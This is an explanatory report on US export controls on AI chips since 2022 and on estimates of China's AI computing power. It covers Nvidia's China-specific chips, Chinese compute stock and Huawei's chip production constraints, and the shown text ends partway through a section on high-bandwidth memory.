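# China's shortage of AI computing power since 2022 and the race with Western labs

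## AI chips and the US export rules since 2022

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the advanced chips that companies use to build and run AI models. In 2024 the Financial Times found that small Chinese providers were still renting out servers with eight of the restricted Nvidia A100 chips for about $6 an hour, compared with about $10 in the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's AI GPUs are cheaper to rent in China*.

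### What the chips do

An AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and building and using the model consist mainly of multiplying and adding numbers on an enormous scale. An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor designed for this arithmetic. An ordinary processor runs a few streams of instructions very fast, while an accelerator does many thousands of multiplications at once. The leading designer is Nvidia, an American company whose chips are made in Taiwan. Nvidia calls them graphics processing units, or GPUs, because they developed from chips for video games.

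A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Engineers measure the training of a model in total FLOP and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, does about 989 trillion FLOP per second (989 teraFLOP/s) with 16-bit numbers, according to Blablová and Rahman (2025) in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI. At that speed, one H100 would do about 8.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day. Chips run slower in practice, and Blablová and Rahman cite tests in which H100s reached 70 to 75% of the theoretical speed. Manufacturers often advertise double this theoretical speed, which holds only if half of the values in a calculation are zeros that the chip can skip. Lenovo Press, which publishes the server maker Lenovo's product guides, lists both speeds for Nvidia's H200, 990 and 1,979 teraFLOP/s.

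To add up a mixed stock of chips, analysts convert each one into H100-equivalents by dividing its peak speed by the H100's. Nvidia's older A100, at 312 teraFLOP/s, equals 0.32 of an H100. The Ascend 910C, an accelerator from the Chinese company Huawei, equals 0.76 at 752 teraFLOP/s. Because the unit counts only peak speed, it can overstate a weaker chip's actual performance. In tests by the Chinese lab DeepSeek, which Blablová and Rahman also cite, the 910C reached about 60% of an H100's performance.

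A chip's usefulness depends on its memory bandwidth as well as its peak speed. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data can move from memory to the processor. When it is low, the processor often sits idle waiting for data, according to *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. To raise bandwidth, chip designers use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that share a package with the processor. HBM accounts for roughly half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip, according to an estimate by Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis that CSIS cites. Memory also improves more slowly than computing speed. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds that 16-bit computing speed doubles every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth take 3.29 to 3.41 years to double.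 Speed therefore grows about fivefold in the time that bandwidth doubles, which makes it harder with each generation to keep the processor busy.

Training a large model also depends on the interconnect, the links between chips. No single chip can train one in a useful time, so developers spread the work over thousands of chips, which have to exchange results throughout. Nvidia's NVLink carries up to 900 gigabytes a second for each H100, compared with 64 for the common standard PCIe 4.0.

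How much each property matters depends on the job. To train a model, the developer runs vast amounts of text through it, measures its errors, adjusts its parameters and repeats. The chips process thousands of words at once and use each parameter they fetch from memory in many calculations, so the limits are usually raw speed and interconnect. Inference means running the finished model for users. A chatbot writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the hardware has to read the parameters again for each token.

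During inference, a chip can spend far more time reading memory than doing arithmetic. A model with 30 billion parameters of 2 bytes each takes up 60 gigabytes. An H100, which reads its memory at 3.35 terabytes a second, needs about 18 milliseconds to read all the parameters once. The arithmetic for one token, at two operations per parameter, takes about 0.06 milliseconds. With a single user, the arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time. Operators reduce this idle time by processing many users' requests together, so that one reading of the parameters serves them all, but memory bandwidth often remains the limit. An export rule that caps raw speed therefore hurts training more than inference, while a cap on memory bandwidth tends to hurt inference more.

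### October 2022: speed and links together

The US restrictions on AI chips began on 26 August 2022, when the government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to export the A100 and the forthcoming H100 to China. The requirement also covered any later chip that equalled the A100 in both peak performance and chip-to-chip connections, as ITPro's *US imposes sanctions on Nvidia's chip sales in China* reported. Six weeks later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, issued a general rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022).

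Under the rule, a chip needed a licence only if it reached both of two thresholds. The first was a total connection speed to other chips, excluding connections to memory, of 600 gigabytes a second. The second was a processing score of 4,800, which BIS calculated by multiplying the chip's operations per second (in trillions) by the number of bits in each operation. At 16 bits, a score of 4,800 means 300 teraFLOP/s. The A100 has 600 gigabytes a second of NVLink bandwidth and scores 4,992 (312 × 16), so BIS had set the thresholds just low enough to cover it. The H100 scores about 15,800.

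BIS would review most applications under a "presumption of denial", which made the licence requirement close to a ban. The rule also covered chips made in foreign factories that rely on American technology or tools, so it applied to the chips Nvidia had made in Taiwan.

The rules restricted only chips that exceeded both limits, so Nvidia needed to get under just one of them, and it slowed the links between chips. The A800 does the same 312 teraFLOP/s as the A100 and reads its memory at about 2 terabytes a second, but Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs* lists its NVLink speed as 400 gigabytes a second. Nvidia made the H800 by applying the same change to the H100. In *ThinkSystem NVIDIA H100 PCIe Gen5 GPU*, Lenovo Press told customers that the H100 was not available in China and pointed them to the H800.

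The plug-in card version of the H800 does 756 teraFLOP/s, the same as the H100 card, which gives it a processing score of about 12,100, two and a half times the threshold. It was still legal because its connections totalled only 528 gigabytes a second, 400 over NVLink and 128 over PCIe. Nvidia also cut the card's 64-bit arithmetic from 26 teraFLOP/s to 0.8, a serious loss for scientific simulation but hardly any for language models, which work with much shorter numbers. For the next year Chinese companies could legally buy accelerators with the full AI speed of the banned ones, and were at a disadvantage mainly when many chips had to work on one job.

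### October 2023: speed alone

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this route on 17 October 2023. In *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), it announced that it was dropping interconnect as a test, so a chip's processing score could subject it to export controls regardless of its links to other chips. It also added a test of "performance density", the processing score divided by the area of the chip's silicon, to block future workarounds such as joining several small chips that were each under the limit.

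According to Export Compliance Daily, the main control covers chips with a score of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. A second, lower band includes chips with a score of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6. To export chips in that band, the seller has to notify the government, which decides within 25 days whether to require a licence. BIS justified the change by saying that some chips below the old limits were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications".

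The agency also began requiring a licence for controlled chips bought anywhere in the world by a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, so Chinese companies could no longer avoid the rules by buying through subsidiaries in other countries. In a stock-exchange filing of August 2026, Nvidia lists the A800, the H800 and the RTX 4090, a video-game card, among the products that the new rules covered.

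Nvidia responded with the H20, this time reducing the chip's computing speed. Tom's Hardware puts the H20 at 3.3 to 6.69 times slower than the H100 in AI work. The larger ratio implies about 148 teraFLOP/s at 16 bits and a score of roughly 2,370, just under the 2,400 at which the notification band begins for less dense chips. According to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores*, a benchmark entry showed 78 active processing blocks, against 132 in the fastest H100s. Disabling that many blocks would still leave well over half the speed, so Nvidia must have slowed the remaining ones as well.

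The rules no longer counted memory or links between chips, and Nvidia gave the H20 plenty of both. The H20 has 96 gigabytes of HBM, compared with the H100's 80, reads it faster, and has full-speed NVLink. In the calculation above, the H20 would read the 60 gigabytes of parameters in 15 milliseconds, compared with 18 for the H100. The H20 was weak for training, but it could outperform the H100, which Washington had barred, at some kinds of inference.

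The table compares these chips with the H200, a newer version of the H100. According to IFP, a Washington think tank, the two use the same processor die, and the H200's advantage comes from more and newer HBM. The H100 figures come from the Nvidia datasheet that Cisco distributes, the H800 figures from Lenovo Press and the H200 figures from Nvidia. An official H20 datasheet is hard to find. When the user 12150073 asked for one on Nvidia's developer forum, in *Do we have manual/datasheet for NVIDIA H20?*, the reply referred them to the sales team. The H20 row therefore relies on Tom's Hardware and Wccftech. The H100 comes as a module for large servers (SXM) and as a slower plug-in card (PCIe), and the H800 card is best compared with the H100 card.

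| Chip | Computing speed at 16 bits, zeros not skipped (teraFLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | NVLink (GB/s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100, SXM module | 990 | 3.35 | 900 |
| H100, PCIe card | 756 | 2.0 | 600 |
| H800, PCIe card | 756 | 2.0 | 400 |
| H20 | about 148 | 4.0 | 900 |
| H200, SXM module | 990 | 4.8 | 900 |

### December 2024: memory

Earlier chip rules had dealt with processors. A Chinese company that designed its own accelerator could still buy high-bandwidth memory (HBM) abroad and package it with its own silicon, and CSIS writes that Chinese firms acquired "massive volumes" of it. The Bureau of Industry and Security restricted that trade on 2 December 2024. In *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), the bureau argued that HBM provides the memory capacity and bandwidth that advanced AI models need, and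 that such models have military and intelligence uses.

The new measure was memory bandwidth density, which is a stack's bandwidth in gigabytes per second divided by its area in square millimetres. Selling a stack above 3.3 to China requires a licence, again with a presumption of denial. The law firm Covington describes the control as covering all HBM stacks then in production (*US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing*, 2024). CSIS places the threshold just above HBM2, which dates from 2016. Even with HBM2, the maker must sell directly to the final user, who may not build it into AI chips.

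SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominate the world market for HBM. An American rule could restrict the two Korean companies because both use American equipment in their factories. CSIS says the main target was Huawei, which was buying its HBM from these firms, mostly Samsung.

The rule did not require Nvidia to redesign anything. A Chinese company could not buy a stack of modern HBM separately, but it could still buy an H20 with 96 gigabytes of HBM inside.

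### 2025: two reversals

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have changed where the controls applied without setting a new technical limit. According to Nvidia's filing, the rule included a worldwide licence requirement for its data-centre products and divided countries into three tiers, with most in the middle one. BIS also meant to control the parameters of some advanced models. Industry and several American allies protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The rule was not formally repealed until November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

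In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to export the H20 to China, along with any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Nvidia had kept or improved both kinds of bandwidth when it cut the chip's arithmetic performance. The company took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use.

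Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied President Trump in person. He argued, according to Blablová and Rahman, that Nvidia stood to lose $5.5 billion and that continued exports would help keep America's lead in AI. In July the company announced that it would get licences after all, and the first arrived in August. American officials expected at least 15% of the revenue in return but never published a regulation requiring it. By then the Chinese government had restricted purchases, and Nvidia could not sell its remaining H20s.

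From February 2026 Washington also licensed sales of small numbers of the H200. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* puts that chip's processing power at more than six times the H20's. But Beijing restricted those H200 sales too, and Nvidia reported in August that they made up less than 1% of its latest quarterly data-centre revenue. Since 19 November 2026 a further BIS rule has required a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world if the seller knows they will go into a data centre that supplies Chinese-owned companies with large amounts of computing power over the internet.

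## How much computing power Chinese companies have

Estimates of China's AI computing power in early 2026 range from about 1 million to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, mainly because researchers count different things. The lower figure, from Epoch AI, covers chips that Chinese companies own and bought openly. The higher one, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, also includes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

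Chinese companies' computing power can be measured in four ways. The first is the stock of chips inside China, which the companies would still have if Washington shut them out of foreign data centres. The second is the stock they use anywhere, including rented chips in Malaysia or Japan, which determines how much training and inference they can do today. The third is annual additions, which show how fast these stocks are growing. Market researchers usually report additions as a number of chips, even though one Huawei 910C is about five times as fast as an Nvidia H20. The fourth is the largest cluster that a single lab can use for one job, which limits its biggest training run. National totals are a poor guide to cluster size because the chips are spread over many competing companies.

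### The stock, source by source

The most detailed count is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, for which Aqib Zakaria added up every supply of chips he could trace in April 2026. He converted the chips to H100-equivalents by comparing their peak speeds with 8-bit numbers to the H100's. For most chips, 16-bit speeds give nearly the same ratio.

| Source | Chips | H100s per chip | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of total |
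| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia A100 | 198,000 | 0.32 | 62,000 | | |
| Nvidia A800 | 121,000 | 0.32 | 38,000 | | |
| Nvidia H800 | 116,000 | 1.0 | 116,000 | | |
| Nvidia H20 | 1,495,000 | 0.15 | 224,000 | | |
| AMD chips | 36,000 | 0.62 | 22,000 | | |
| All legal imports | 1,966,000 | | 463,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Huawei 910B | 600,000 | 0.34 | 202,000 | | |
| Huawei 910C | 650,000 | 0.77 | 499,000 | | |
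| Alibaba's T-Head | 470,000 | 0.15 | 71,000 | | |
| Eight other Chinese makers | 725,000 | 0.18 | 133,000 | | |
| All Chinese-made chips | 2,445,000 | | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 32% |
| Smuggled chips, 2024 and 2025 | | | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | 16% |
| Everything inside China | | | 1.8 million | | 64% |
| Chips rented abroad | | | 1.0 million | 600,000–1.8 million | 36% |
| Everything Chinese companies use | | | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | 100% |

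Legal imports are the most reliable part of the count because Nvidia and AMD publish accounts. The H20 makes up three quarters of the imported chips but less than half of their computing power. Zakaria points out that the unit used to measure computing power understates the H20's value for inference.

The main uncertainty about Chinese-made chips is how much computing power each one delivers in practice. Huawei supplies more than three quarters of their nominal computing power. If Huawei's 910C performs at 60% of an H100, as DeepSeek measured, Huawei's total falls by about 110,000 H100-equivalents.

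The smuggling estimate is much weaker. For 2024, Zakaria used the think tank CNAS's median of 140,000 chips, with a range of 17,500 to 780,000. For 2025, he ran a simulation that drew thousands of random combinations of plausible inputs. He raised his median for that year from 240,000 to 312,000 in response to news of a single alleged scheme worth $2.6 billion. Later the same month, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) put smuggling through 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

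Rented chips are the largest and least certain item. Zakaria gave each known project a range, the biggest being a ByteDance cluster with Oracle in Johor, Malaysia, and then applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered deals. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, instead tried to find upper and lower bounds. She started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025 and subtracted chips sold to China, chips whose owners do not rent them out and chips that American labs use. That left about 9 million that Chinese customers could in theory rent. Reported deals added up to only about 670,000, and King thinks the true figure is close to that.

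*Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) quotes a Chinese estimate, by Sigrid Wang of the advisory firm Hutong Research, that overseas centres supply roughly 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese firms. If the 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China are the other 70%, Chinese firms rent about 780,000 more abroad. That is below Zakaria's median but well within his range.

Zakaria's overall range of 1.8 to 4.8 million looks too wide for 90% confidence. Its limits are the sums of the four low ends and the four high ends, so the total would fall near either limit only if all four estimates were badly off in the same direction. If the errors are independent, a rough calculation gives a range of about 2.2 to 4 million.

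### A check from the demand side

In ChinaTalk's companion article of the same title, Nick Corvino estimated how many chips China's AI workloads would require and also arrived at 2.8 million. Zakaria thought the match suggested that the estimates might be roughly right, while Corvino warned that both could be wrong in ways that happened to cancel out.

Corvino first estimated that inference for chatbots, business software, recommendation feeds, surveillance and other uses would keep 237,000 H100-equivalents running around the clock. He estimated that chips serving users are busy about 55% of the time, so China would need about 431,000 of them. Adding 128,000 for training gave a minimum of about 558,000. To estimate China's total stock, including chips in transit or waiting for work, he divided that minimum by 20%, his guess for the share of all chips in use at any given moment.

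This last step allows for idle time twice, because the 558,000 already include idle chips. By Corvino's figures, an average of about 271,000 chips are in use at any moment, 237,000 for inference and 34,000 for training. Dividing that total by 20% gives about 1.4 million. Even with his method, the result ranges from 1.9 million if 30% of chips are busy to 5.6 million if 10% are. The match with Zakaria's count is therefore very weak evidence that either figure is right. Corvino's minimum is more useful, though it too depends on guesses about business and government use.

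### Where the estimates overlap

Replacing the 452,000 in the table with Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 smuggled chips would raise the total to about 3.1 million.

Rented chips cause a bigger problem in international comparisons. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns each chip to its owner, so a chip that ByteDance rents from Oracle counts as Oracle's. Comparing ChinaTalk's figure of 2.8 million with the holdings of American cloud companies therefore counts that chip on both sides. Smuggled chips are also counted twice, since Nvidia first sold them to a buyer elsewhere.

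Sales data also include chips that are not yet in use. Epoch AI generally counts a chip once its maker has recorded the revenue, which may happen when a server assembler receives it, weeks or months before it runs in a data centre.

### Why official totals in exaflops mislead

Chinese officials report national computing capacity in exaflops, or billions of billions of operations per second. One exaflop at 16-bit precision equals about 1,000 H100s. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) gives the official figure for June 2025 as 788 exaflops, or about 800,000 H100-equivalents. The market research firm IDC expected 1,037 exaflops by the end of 2025, but a reader of ChinaTalk pointed to a government speech that gave 1,590 for that date, about 50% more.

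The totals are hard to compare partly because they may assume different numerical precision. Many chips do twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and counting the zeros a chip skips doubles the advertised speed again. The 788 exaflops figure is for 16-bit numbers. If the 1,590 exaflops figure is too, it equals 1.6 million H100s, close to Zakaria's figure of 1.8 million inside China. If it is for 8-bit numbers, it equals only 800,000.

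Some totals also combine planned capacity with working machines. Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) identified more than 750 exaflops of projected capacity, compared with Beijing's goal of 105 exaflops for 2025. By mid-2024 China had built or announced more than 250 AI data centres. Spread evenly over 250 sites, 788 exaflops would come to about 3,200 H100-equivalents each, far too few for a leading model. Exaflop totals also count idle chips the same as busy ones.

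### What China added in 2025 and 2026

Wang estimates that Nvidia had 55% of China's AI chip market in 2025. Yet Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia over the past year as China's main source of AI computing power. Both can be right if Wang's figure is a share of units or spending, because each of Nvidia's H20 chips adds little to a total measured in H100-equivalents.

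Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market fell to 34% in the first half of 2026, according to IDC figures in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Nvidia shipped 678,000 accelerators, 44% fewer than a year earlier, while Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000. These figures imply that about 2 million chips were shipped in total. Huawei's chips would provide as much computing power as about 190,000 H100s if they all matched the 910B, or about 440,000 if they all matched the 910C.

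Nvidia's part is harder to convert into H100-equivalents. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 noted in *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) that IDC did not specify which products it had counted. If the chips were all as slow as the H20, they would add about 100,000 H100-equivalents; if they were all H200s, they would add 678,000. Nvidia's accounts suggest that its licensed sales in those months were not large, so IDC probably included other products, perhaps workstation cards or chips that arrived without a licence. Adding IDC's figure to an estimate of smuggling could therefore count the same chips twice.

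According to a forecast from early 2026, China would acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents that year, not counting rented chips, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. The B300 is a newer Nvidia chip about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so this equals about 800,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 380,000 to 1.5 million.

Much then depended on the H200, which Washington had begun to license. In November, about 600,000 H200s were stockpiled in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). At one H100-equivalent per chip, this stockpile equalled three quarters of the forecast. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) reported that some H200s did reach the mainland.

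On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced that the company had stopped these shipments after selling $2.4 billion worth in the latest quarter, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia also left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its next forecast, according to Betz's *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026). The $2.4 billion cannot have covered most of the Hong Kong stockpile, because that would mean a price of $4,000 a chip. EconoTimes found that a Chinese university paid 437,350 yuan, or roughly $60,000, for each chip in October. Even at a third of that price, $2.4 billion would buy only about 120,000 chips. Legal H200s therefore probably added far less to China's stock in 2026 than the licences allowed. Huawei's shipments alone, however, may have reached the bottom of the forecast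 range by June.

In October the Financial Times reported that Chinese companies had bought more than a million Nvidia chips in a year. These were gaming and workstation cards rather than data-centre accelerators like the H200, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia GPUs in a single year*. A card that stays below the main American export threshold does less than 300 teraFLOP/s at 16-bit precision, under a third of an H100's speed. A million of them would add at most about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and they would be hard to use together on one large job.

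Demand for such cards has since grown greatly. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's new RTX PRO 5500 cards, worth over $35 billion at list price, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Nvidia might fill only 5 to 10% of those orders, according to Stan's *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (2026). In November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* put the orders at $70 billion and the share Nvidia could deliver at about 1%.

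The Korean journalist 정 (2026) reported in *中, 美 규제 피해 엔비디아 PC용 GPU 대량 확보* that Chinese orders for Nvidia's PC graphics cards had passed 10 million by December, and that Nvidia planned to make 6 million over the next one to two years. In early tests, ByteDance and other companies had found that large groups of the cards could train small models, though with higher power and running costs. For now, the orders are better evidence of Chinese companies' shortage of computing power than of how much they have.

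### China beside the United States

*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026) puts the world's AI computing power at about 20 million H100-equivalents in early 2026. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled and rented chips.

| Group | H100-equivalents | Date | Basis | Source |
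| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five American companies | about 14 million | end of 2025 | owned | Epoch AI |
| Google alone | about 5 million | end of 2025 | owned, including chips it rents out | Epoch AI |
| Leading US labs together | about 5 million | May 2026 | used at cloud companies | derived from King |
| Chinese companies | just over 1 million | end of 2025 | owned, without smuggled chips | Epoch AI |
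| Chinese companies | about 2.8 million | April 2026 | owned, smuggled and rented | ChinaTalk |

The five American companies thus own about 13 times as much computing power as all Chinese companies have openly bought. Adding smuggled and rented chips to the Chinese side cuts the ratio to about five. King expected the gap in ownership to be wider in 2026, with China owning less than 5% as much as the United States.

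Older comparisons gave China a larger share. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put the United States at 75% of total performance and China at 15%, but its dataset covered only large AI supercomputers. Epoch AI found that China's share of chip ownership has since been falling, even though its stock has grown. It expects that Huawei's plans will not close the gap this decade.

Individual labs are harder to compare, because who owns chips is a poor guide to who uses them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips. Google owns a quarter of the world's stock of AI chips, but its lab, Google DeepMind, shares them with outside customers and with products such as search and advertising. OpenAI alone has about as much computing power as the entire Chinese AI industry, according to one estimate in Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*. That is plausible if the estimate counts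 only the 1 to 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China. It is harder to believe if the estimate also counts chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, since OpenAI would then be using more than half of the 5 million H100-equivalents that King's figures imply for all the leading American labs.

No Chinese lab appears to be among the five largest users of computing power. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI as the developers with the most capacity in 2025 and 2026. Totals for ByteDance, Alibaba and DeepSeek are much harder to determine. ByteDance and Alibaba have their own data centres and also rent abroad. DeepSeek faces waits of more than a year for the latest Chinese chips, according to Kok and colleagues, and start-ups such as Moonshot AI may have to rent from their larger rivals.

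### The largest cluster for one job

A company with 100,000 chips in ten cities cannot easily train one model on all of them. The size of its largest linked group of chips therefore matters more than its total, and few Chinese labs are confirmed to have a group near American scale. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Japan, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). A B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so these chips provide about as much computing power as 34,000 H100s. By contrast, Blablová and Rahman wrote in July 2025 that frontier training used hundreds of thousands of chips, while Huawei's published training runs on its own hardware had used only several thousand.

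China has planned bigger sites. Companies intended to put more than 115,000 H100s and H200s into 39 data centres, mostly in Xinjiang and Qinghai, and to concentrate about 80,500 of them together, according to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*. But the companies could not legally buy these chips at the time. King notes that American licences for the H200 reportedly allowed each customer no more than 75,000, so even a company that received its full quota would have had fewer than 80,500.

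Foreign data centres offered a way around the limit, since no such cap applied to rented chips. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment. ChinaTalk's Zakaria doubted that Chinese labs could use foreign data centres for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. That objection is weak because, during training, the chips exchange results mainly with one another inside the data centre.

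## Why China cannot yet make enough advanced chips

Huawei, a maker of phones and network equipment, is China's main supplier of accelerators. It designs the Ascend chips but relies on other companies to manufacture most of the parts. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, makes processor dies, the pieces of silicon that carry the circuits. CXMT, the country's largest memory maker, is starting to supply high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Packaging firms then join the dies and the memory into a finished chip.

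The part that is scarcest relative to the number each chip needs limits output. Suppose Huawei has 1.6 million good dies and 2.4 million memory stacks for its Ascend 910C, which uses two dies and eight stacks per chip. It has enough dies for 800,000 chips but only enough stacks for 300,000, so a million dies would be left over. With 800,000 more stacks, it could make another 100,000 chips, but more dies would not increase output. An export rule therefore cuts output at once only if it covers the scarcest part or makes another part even scarcer.

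### Lithography without the best machines

Chips are made on wafers, which are thin discs of silicon. Lithography machines use light to project the circuit pattern onto the wafer. A finer pattern fits more transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, into the same area. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and American and Dutch export controls keep them out of China. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC uses older machines whose light has a longer wavelength, so it has to build up the finest patterns in several exposures. This takes longer, costs more and creates more chances for error.

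SMIC's best mass-production process, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to a 2026 study of Huawei's plans by Epoch AI. The process that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC uses for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits about 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold advantage through 2030, since China is unlikely to have its own advanced lithography machines before then.

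The controls on older machines are looser. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis for SemiAnalysis, points out that ASML's NXT:1980 machine can make chips of the 7-nanometre generation, which includes Nvidia's A100. ASML is still allowed to sell it to China, even to some SMIC plants. Washington also tends to exempt Japanese and Dutch firms from new equipment rules and wait for their governments to pass matching ones, which often takes six months or never happens. Chinese chipmakers use the delay to order years' worth of machines. Huawei, which is building its own factories, spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024. Only three companies in the world spent more.

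### Wafer capacity and yield

SemiAnalysis estimates that SMIC could process about 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres or better by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* describes a plan to increase capacity fivefold in two years, to 100,000. That implies a starting point of only 20,000, so outsiders disagree about how much SMIC can make.

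Many of the dies on each wafer do not work. The share that work, called the yield, falls exponentially with die area, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone processor with an assumed yield of 70%. At the same defect density, an 800-square-millimetre die would have a yield of 12%. The table applies this calculation to Huawei's accelerators, using a standard formula for how many dies fit on a round wafer. SMIC does not publish its actual yields.

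| Die | Area (mm²) | Yield at this defect density | Good dies per wafer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Huawei phone processor | 137 | 70% | about 320 |
| Ascend 950 | about 400 | 35% | about 50 |
| Ascend 910C | about 665 | 18% | about 14 |

Even at 14 good dies per wafer, 20,000 wafers a month would supply 3.4 million dies a year, enough for 1.7 million 910Cs. Patel and colleagues, using their own yield estimates, concluded that SMIC would stop being the bottleneck by the end of 2025.

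Poor yields affect how powerful each chip can be. Huawei's 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, has two dies of about 400 square millimetres, while the 910C has two of about 665. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank the dies to get more working ones from SMIC. According to its specifications, the 950 is slower than the 910C. The Council on Foreign Relations sees this as a possible sign that SMIC is struggling and that TSMC made most or all of the dies in earlier Ascend chips.

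Production is also slow. JP Morgan estimates, according to Tom's Hardware, that SMIC and its partners need about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend chip, compared with about three at TSMC. An increase in wafer production therefore takes most of a year to reach customers.

SMIC has little room for extra orders, but that does not make Ascend dies the scarcest part. The company used 97.3% of its capacity in the third quarter of 2026, up from 93.7% in the second, according to 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026). That figure covers everything SMIC makes, and consumer electronics accounted for 41% of its wafer revenue. Its total capacity is equivalent to roughly half a million 30-centimetre wafers a month, so 60,000 advanced wafers would be about an eighth of it. According to *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026),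 co-chief executive Zhao Haijun reported unexpectedly strong demand for AI-related chips, but the examples were supporting parts such as controllers and specialty memory.

### Dies from Taiwan

While SMIC was building up capacity, Huawei obtained dies from TSMC. The United States had cut Huawei off from TSMC's factories in 2020, but Huawei bought about $500 million worth of 7-nanometre wafers through another company, Sophgo, according to Epoch AI. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies. Each 910C uses two, so that would be enough for about 1.45 million 910Cs.

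A stock of TSMC dies supported much of Huawei's production in 2024 and 2025. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei shipped about 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. Engineers who took apart an Ascend 910C found TSMC dies and South Korean memory inside. SemiAnalysis expected the stock of dies to run out by about the middle of 2026. By then SMIC could make enough dies to replace it, but Huawei had no comparable replacement for the Korean memory.

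### High-bandwidth memory

China built up its stock of foreign HBM before the American controls of December 2024 took full effect. Companies had until 31 December to comply, and in the final month Samsung alone shipped 7 million stacks to China. Patel and colleagues estimate the total stock at 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs.

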